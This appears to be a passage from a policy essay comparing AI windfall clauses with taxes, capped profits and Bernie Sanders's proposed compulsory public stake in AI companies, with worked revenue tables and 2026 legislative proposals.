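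O'Keefe and colleagues define a "firm" broadly enough to include a nation, but they wrote their report about private companies. A government laboratory may sell nothing and report no profit. Its gains could appear as cheaper public services or a stronger army, and the windfall function counts neither. If the laboratory promised to share its gains and the government broke that promise, a foreign distributor might have to sue in that government's own courts.

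Taxation doesn't solve this problem, because a government that taxes its own laboratory only moves money from one public account to another. Its citizens may benefit anyway, but people in other countries would have no claim without a treaty. Bostrom hoped that voluntary promises would eventually develop into treaties, which are most needed when a state owns the laboratory.

Suppose an AI company saves its customers $2 trillion a year through lower prices and keeps $100 billion as profit. It owes nothing under the sketched function, because payments start at $126 billion in annual profit. A 21% tax on its profit would raise at most $21 billion. If the customers were households that spent the full $2 trillion on other things, a 10% tax on consumption would raise about $200 billion.

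A windfall clause that ignores the gains customers get from lower prices can still serve its purpose if the aim is to prevent a dangerous concentration of wealth, because lower prices already prevent much of it. But if the aim is to support people who lost their jobs, cheap AI is a poor substitute for an income, which a consumption tax could fund.

A windfall clause with rising rates collects less when profits are spread over many companies. If twenty AI companies each earned profits equal to 0.5% of gross world product (GWP), each would owe nothing on the first 0.1% and 1% of the remaining 0.4%, or 0.004% of GWP. Together they would earn 10% of GWP and owe 0.08%, which is 0.8% of their profits. A single company that earned the same 10% would owe about 18% of its profits.

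The table shows how much the clause would collect in the 2026 economy if the same total profit, $12.6 trillion, went to different numbers of companies.

| Number of companies | Profit of each (% of GWP) | Total owed | Share of total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $2.28 trillion | 18.1% |
| 2 | 5 | $2.04 trillion | 16.2% |
| 5 | 2 | $1.32 trillion | 10.5% |
| 10 | 1 | $114 billion | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.5 | $101 billion | 0.8% |
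| 100 | 0.1 | $0 | 0% |

The total falls by more than 90% between five companies and ten, because none of the ten reaches the 20% bracket. With twenty companies, each would still earn $632 billion a year, more than four times what NVIDIA earned in its last full fiscal year.

This result makes sense if the danger is the power of one company, since twenty rivals can restrain each other, but much less sense if the danger is inequality. A person who owns 1% of each of the twenty companies is as rich as someone who owns 1% of the single large company, and competition between the companies does not make a worker replaced by AI any better off.

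The companies could fix this by signing a joint clause that set the rate from their combined profit. Each of the twenty would then pay 18%, or $114 billion instead of $5 billion. But each company's bill would depend on its rivals' profits, and every new signatory would raise the rate for the others, so companies would have good reason not to sign. A flat tax on profits avoids the problem because it collects the same share from twenty companies as from one.

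### Forbidding, capping or sharing extreme gains

A rule for extreme wealth can prohibit it, cap it or require companies to share it. A prohibition would make it illegal for a company to earn more than a certain amount. A cap would let the company earn more but send everything above the limit to someone else. A sharing rule would take only part of each additional dollar.

Suppose a company earns 2% of GWP and could reach 3% by improving its AI. The improvement would bring in an extra $1.26 trillion a year. If each rule takes effect at 2%, the company faces the following choices.

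| Rule | What the company keeps of the extra profit | What the public receives | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Nothing, and it may face a penalty | Nothing directly | A regulator able to order lower prices or break up the company |
| Cap | Nothing | Up to $1.26 trillion | An audit of all returns, and someone able to refuse changes to the cap |
| Share at 20% | $1.01 trillion | $253 billion | A reliable profit figure and a body able to collect each year |

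A company that can't keep profit above a cap may not make the improvements needed to earn it. It may also comply with the cap by cutting its prices, which would benefit its customers, or by splitting into several companies with the same owners. Taking 100% of the profit above the cap could raise the most money in theory, but taking 20% would raise more if companies under a cap didn't try to earn that profit.

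Incentives matter less if the company no longer needs to do much to earn its windfall. If it already controls a technology that everyone must use, and would keep making money even if it stopped improving that technology, a cap could take nearly all of the extra profit without losing much innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with a windfall has already gained a great deal from innovating, so distributing those gains may matter more at that stage than encouraging further innovation. They add that the public has some claim to a return because it has subsidized AI through basic research and education.

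Nobody can know in advance which kind of windfall will occur. Sharing is therefore the safer rule, because a rate of 20% or even 50% does limited damage if effort still matters. A cap is better suited to a company whose controlling owner also receives the money above the cap, as OpenAI's nonprofit would have.

Companies can voluntarily adopt a cap or a sharing rule, but a prohibition on extreme gains should come from the state. A voluntary prohibition would be almost impossible to enforce, because a company that broke it would not owe anyone a definite sum. It would also do little for the public unless the profits the company gave up went to its customers.

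### Could antitrust law do the job?

The closest existing thing to a prohibition is antitrust law, which protects competition. American courts have used it to break up very large companies. But as O'Keefe and colleagues explain, a company doesn't break American antitrust law merely by having a monopoly or charging monopoly prices. It breaks the law only if it gained or kept its monopoly through anticompetitive conduct, such as forcing customers to avoid its rivals. The Supreme Court has reasoned that the chance to charge high prices, at least for a while, encourages companies to take risks and innovate.

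A company that earned 2% of GWP just by having the best AI would therefore be hard to prosecute. AI may also be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large company can serve everyone more cheaply than several smaller ones. Breaking up such a company could make AI more expensive.

Antitrust enforcement could also reduce what a windfall clause collects. If a court split a company earning 10% of gross world product into twenty equal parts and their combined profits stayed the same, the clause would lose 96% of its revenue. But competition between the parts would probably lower prices, so the public would benefit from those instead.

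### What a tax can do that a pledge can't

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes have important advantages. A democratic legislature has more legitimacy than a charity, and a government has more power to make companies pay. A tax also covers companies that would never have volunteered.

Windfall clauses share a weakness with corporate taxes, because both take money from all shareholders, including people with small pensions, and perhaps from workers through lower wages. For this reason, some economists think the ideal tax on corporate income is zero and that governments should tax rich shareholders directly. But a clause for companies is easier to arrange than one for shareholders, because far fewer companies have a chance of a windfall.

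Compulsory taxes do not guarantee much revenue either. The American corporate tax rate is 21%, but Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Neither a tax on profits nor the windfall clause collects anything from a company that is reinvesting everything. Even so, if the twenty companies in the earlier example were taxed at only Meta's 3.6%, they would owe $455 billion, over four times what the clause would collect from them.

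Job losses could also reduce government revenue just as more people need help. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, through income and payroll taxes. Brookings' *Public finance in the age of AI*, a working paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, warns that advanced AI could gradually erode taxes on wages and human consumption. In the longer term, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*, governments may want to tax the resources that AI systems themselves accumulate.

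Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI, from charges on data centres to a windfall profits tax, and members of Congress have proposed several of them. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would pay for work in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", which would use the profits of technology companies to address job losses (*Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, Roll Call, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden wants to limit tax benefits for new data centres and tax them to help affected workers and communities.

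A token tax can raise money from a company with no profit, but it is hard to define. One expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asked how anyone could identify a single token when companies can divide and rearrange them in countless ways. A company could redesign its models to use fewer, larger tokens and owe less for the same work. The tax would also raise the price of useful AI, whether or not it made anyone a fortune.

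Some experts doubt that AI needs special taxes. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that he did not expect AI to displace workers too quickly for society to cope, and that governments can keep taxing income and consumption. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, argues against designing taxes for "outlandish" scenarios and prefers reforms useful in any case, such as better unemployment insurance.

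That is a good objection to a tax that slows down AI today in case it causes a crisis later, but a weak one to a windfall tax that starts at 1% of GWP, because companies would pay nothing unless the extreme scenario occurred. O'Keefe and colleagues present this as an advantage of their clause, but a legislature could copy it, and could enact the tax before any company had the money to lobby against it.

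A national tax would still give most of the world nothing. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a compulsory worldwide tax with higher rates for more profitable companies. Like other taxes, it would apply to companies that had made no pledge, and like a windfall clause, it would aim to benefit people worldwide. But it would need broad international agreement, and if each company's rate depended on its own profit, it would collect less from many medium-sized companies than from one giant with the same total profit.

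### A compulsory public stake

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) would take shares instead of profits. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it, so a company with 100 shares would give the government another 100.

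Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, reports that Sanders expected the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion in shares. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, or about $350 billion, on payments to Americans and services such as health care. That is roughly $1,000 per person, which matches Sanders's estimate.

The money would have to come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is 17 times what NVIDIA returned to its shareholders in its last full fiscal year, partly through share buybacks, which would bring the fund no cash. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth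 fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The tax would be far larger than any voluntary pledge. Pollard reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading. Half of that is $750 billion, compared with the $70 billion in shares that the company gave its Public Benefit Fund. The government's new shares would also dilute existing charitable stakes, reducing the OpenAI Foundation's from about 26% to 13%.

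Several parts of the bill deal with problems that make private promises weak:

- If a company later issues more shares, it must give the government an equal number, so the public stake never falls below half.
- A company that underpays would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%. Courts usually refuse to enforce penalties like this in a private contract.
- If a foreign company buys an American AI company and the old shareholders end up with most of the buyer's stock, the tax rules would generally treat the buyer as American.

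The first of these would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and the government and private shareholders own half each. The company sells $100 billion of new shares, which raises its value to $1.1 trillion. The government still owns half, now worth $550 billion, although it has paid nothing. The new investors need $100 billion in shares for their money, so the original private shareholders are left with $450 billion. They have lost $50 billion, or 50 cents for every dollar raised. Companies would therefore rely more on loans and their own profits, and young companies that have neither might struggle to grow.

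The bill also transfers power, which a windfall clause leaves with the company. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's financial interests. The President would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from the same party. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop AI developments that would cause widespread job losses, and he told reporters that the commissioners would be accountable to the public in a way that executives are not.

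Opponents see that power as the main danger. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects to giving the state so much control and argues that the government would never let companies it partly owned fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could use other money, and it might want to if millions of people depended on AI dividends.

O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that buying a large stake in AI companies would be extremely expensive, that companies could use takeover defences to resist, and that courts might require the government to pay compensation if it took the shares instead. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a reply by the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They argue that a tax paid in shares would cost the government nothing and would be more democratic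 than deals between a president and individual companies, because Congress would have to enact it.

As for compensation, LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that a government can collect taxes in forms other than cash. In 1929, the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. The case supports the general principle, but the shells did not give Maryland votes in the businesses that supplied them, and a court could treat a tax that takes half the ownership of a company very differently.

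The next table applies the four test cases to each approach, assuming that all the rules are in force and that governments can enforce them.

| Case | Windfall clause | Flat national tax on profits | Compulsory 50% public stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that never signed | Collects nothing | Covers companies the country can tax | Covers companies above the sales threshold |
| State laboratory | Needs the government's consent | Moves money within the government | Adds little, because the public already owns it |
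| Gains passed on as lower prices | Collects little | Collects little | Gives the public a stake, but pays small dividends |
| Twenty companies at 0.5% of GWP | Collects 0.8% of profits | Collects the same share as from one company | Takes half of each company |

### Why start with pledges, then?

O'Keefe and colleagues' best argument is that a pledge requires a company's agreement, while a tax requires a political majority. Events in 2026 suggest that a pledge can be faster. Roll Call considered Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, whereas Anthropic moved its first shares into its fund about a month after announcing the plan. But a wholly owned fund is much easier to create than a binding windfall clause, and companies have been no quicker to sign such clauses than legislatures have been to pass windfall taxes.

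A promise made early might also survive lobbying better than a tax proposed later, because a company that already has a windfall could spend heavily to stop Congress from taxing it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the company could use the same resources to escape a contract, and that public anger might overcome the lobbying. They hope that an early agreement could avoid the fight, which would waste money on both sides.

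The other main argument for a windfall clause is that it can share money globally, which remains the strongest reason to want one even where taxes work well. This argument applies only if the distributor spends the money abroad. OpenAI's offer of shares to the American government shows that a voluntary promise, like a tax, can benefit only one country.

The case for making law the general rule is stronger, because a rule for AI wealth has to cover companies that don't want to share. A pledge can still be useful before a law exists, or in addition to a law that helps only one country.

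### When should a tax replace the clause?

A company that had signed a windfall clause might later owe money under both the clause and a new windfall tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest reducing its obligation under the clause if the total is too high. In their full report, they would tentatively let an "appropriate" tax replace the clause, which could be a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy but not a badly designed national one.

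The drafters can't describe every acceptable tax decades in advance, so O'Keefe and colleagues would let the company petition an independent international body of legal and ethical experts to decide whether a tax should replace all or part of the clause.

That body would need a careful rule for how a windfall tax affects what a company owes under the clause. Suppose a company owes $264 billion under the clause and its government introduces a windfall tax of $100 billion. If the tax replaced the entire clause, the company would save $164 billion, which would give it a strong reason to lobby for a weak tax.

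The contract could instead subtract each dollar of tax from what the company owes, leaving $164 billion for the distributor. But this would give the government a reason to raise its tax to $264 billion. The company would pay no more in total, the government would keep everything, and people in other countries would get nothing.

A better rule would credit the company only for tax revenue that serves the purpose of the clause. If the government spent $30 billion of a $100 billion windfall tax on people in other countries, the company could subtract $30 billion and would owe the distributor $234 billion. Including the tax, it would pay $334 billion, or about 13% of its profit, which seems bearable. The rule would also give the government a reason to spend more of the money abroad if it wanted to reduce the burden on its own company. A separate limit on the total could protect the company from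 a very high tax.

### Do pledges delay legislation?

Companies and the public want partly opposite things from a pledge. A company may sign because it expects its generosity to discourage new taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues hope the clause will be a "catalyst" for discussion of other solutions, including taxation. They also acknowledge the risk of "moral licensing", in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly, and the related risk that a pledge will give a company political cover. They answer only that the clause may be worthwhile anyway.

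Events in 2026 offer some evidence that companies' proposals can encourage legislation. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April. Sanders introduced his bill in June, and its opening section cites OpenAI's proposal, along with one from Anthropic for a sovereign wealth fund, as evidence that "industry leaders" support the idea. Sanders could use the companies' endorsement of public ownership in principle to argue for a far larger stake than OpenAI later offered.

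Leading executives have also accepted taxes in principle. In June, Dario Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This position makes it harder for Anthropic to present its fund as a substitute for taxes.

New proposals also kept appearing after OpenAI's offer of shares became public that summer. Wyden announced his plan in August, and by late September both Casar's and Kelly's bills had followed. The public remained interested too. Ramzanali cites a poll by the political group Project 270 in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

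None of this shows that pledges make a law more likely to pass. These proposals came in response to fears about jobs and to rapidly rising valuations, and senators might have introduced the same bills if the companies had offered nothing. Any delay caused by pledges would also be hard to see, because it would be a vote that never happened or a tax rate that quietly fell during negotiations. Gordon and Patel describe another obstacle, unrelated to pledges, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. They write that lawmakers have been arguing about which tax to choose before deciding what it should achieve.

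Companies' lobbying would be better evidence than their announcements. Sanders said that AI companies' ability to spend money against their political opponents hinders his conversations with executives. Anthropic's promise to keep its fund's shares out of politics doesn't cover the rest of the company's money. A windfall clause could bar the signatory from opposing any tax that meets the conditions for replacing the clause. A company that accepted this condition would give up the political protection that a pledge might otherwise provide.
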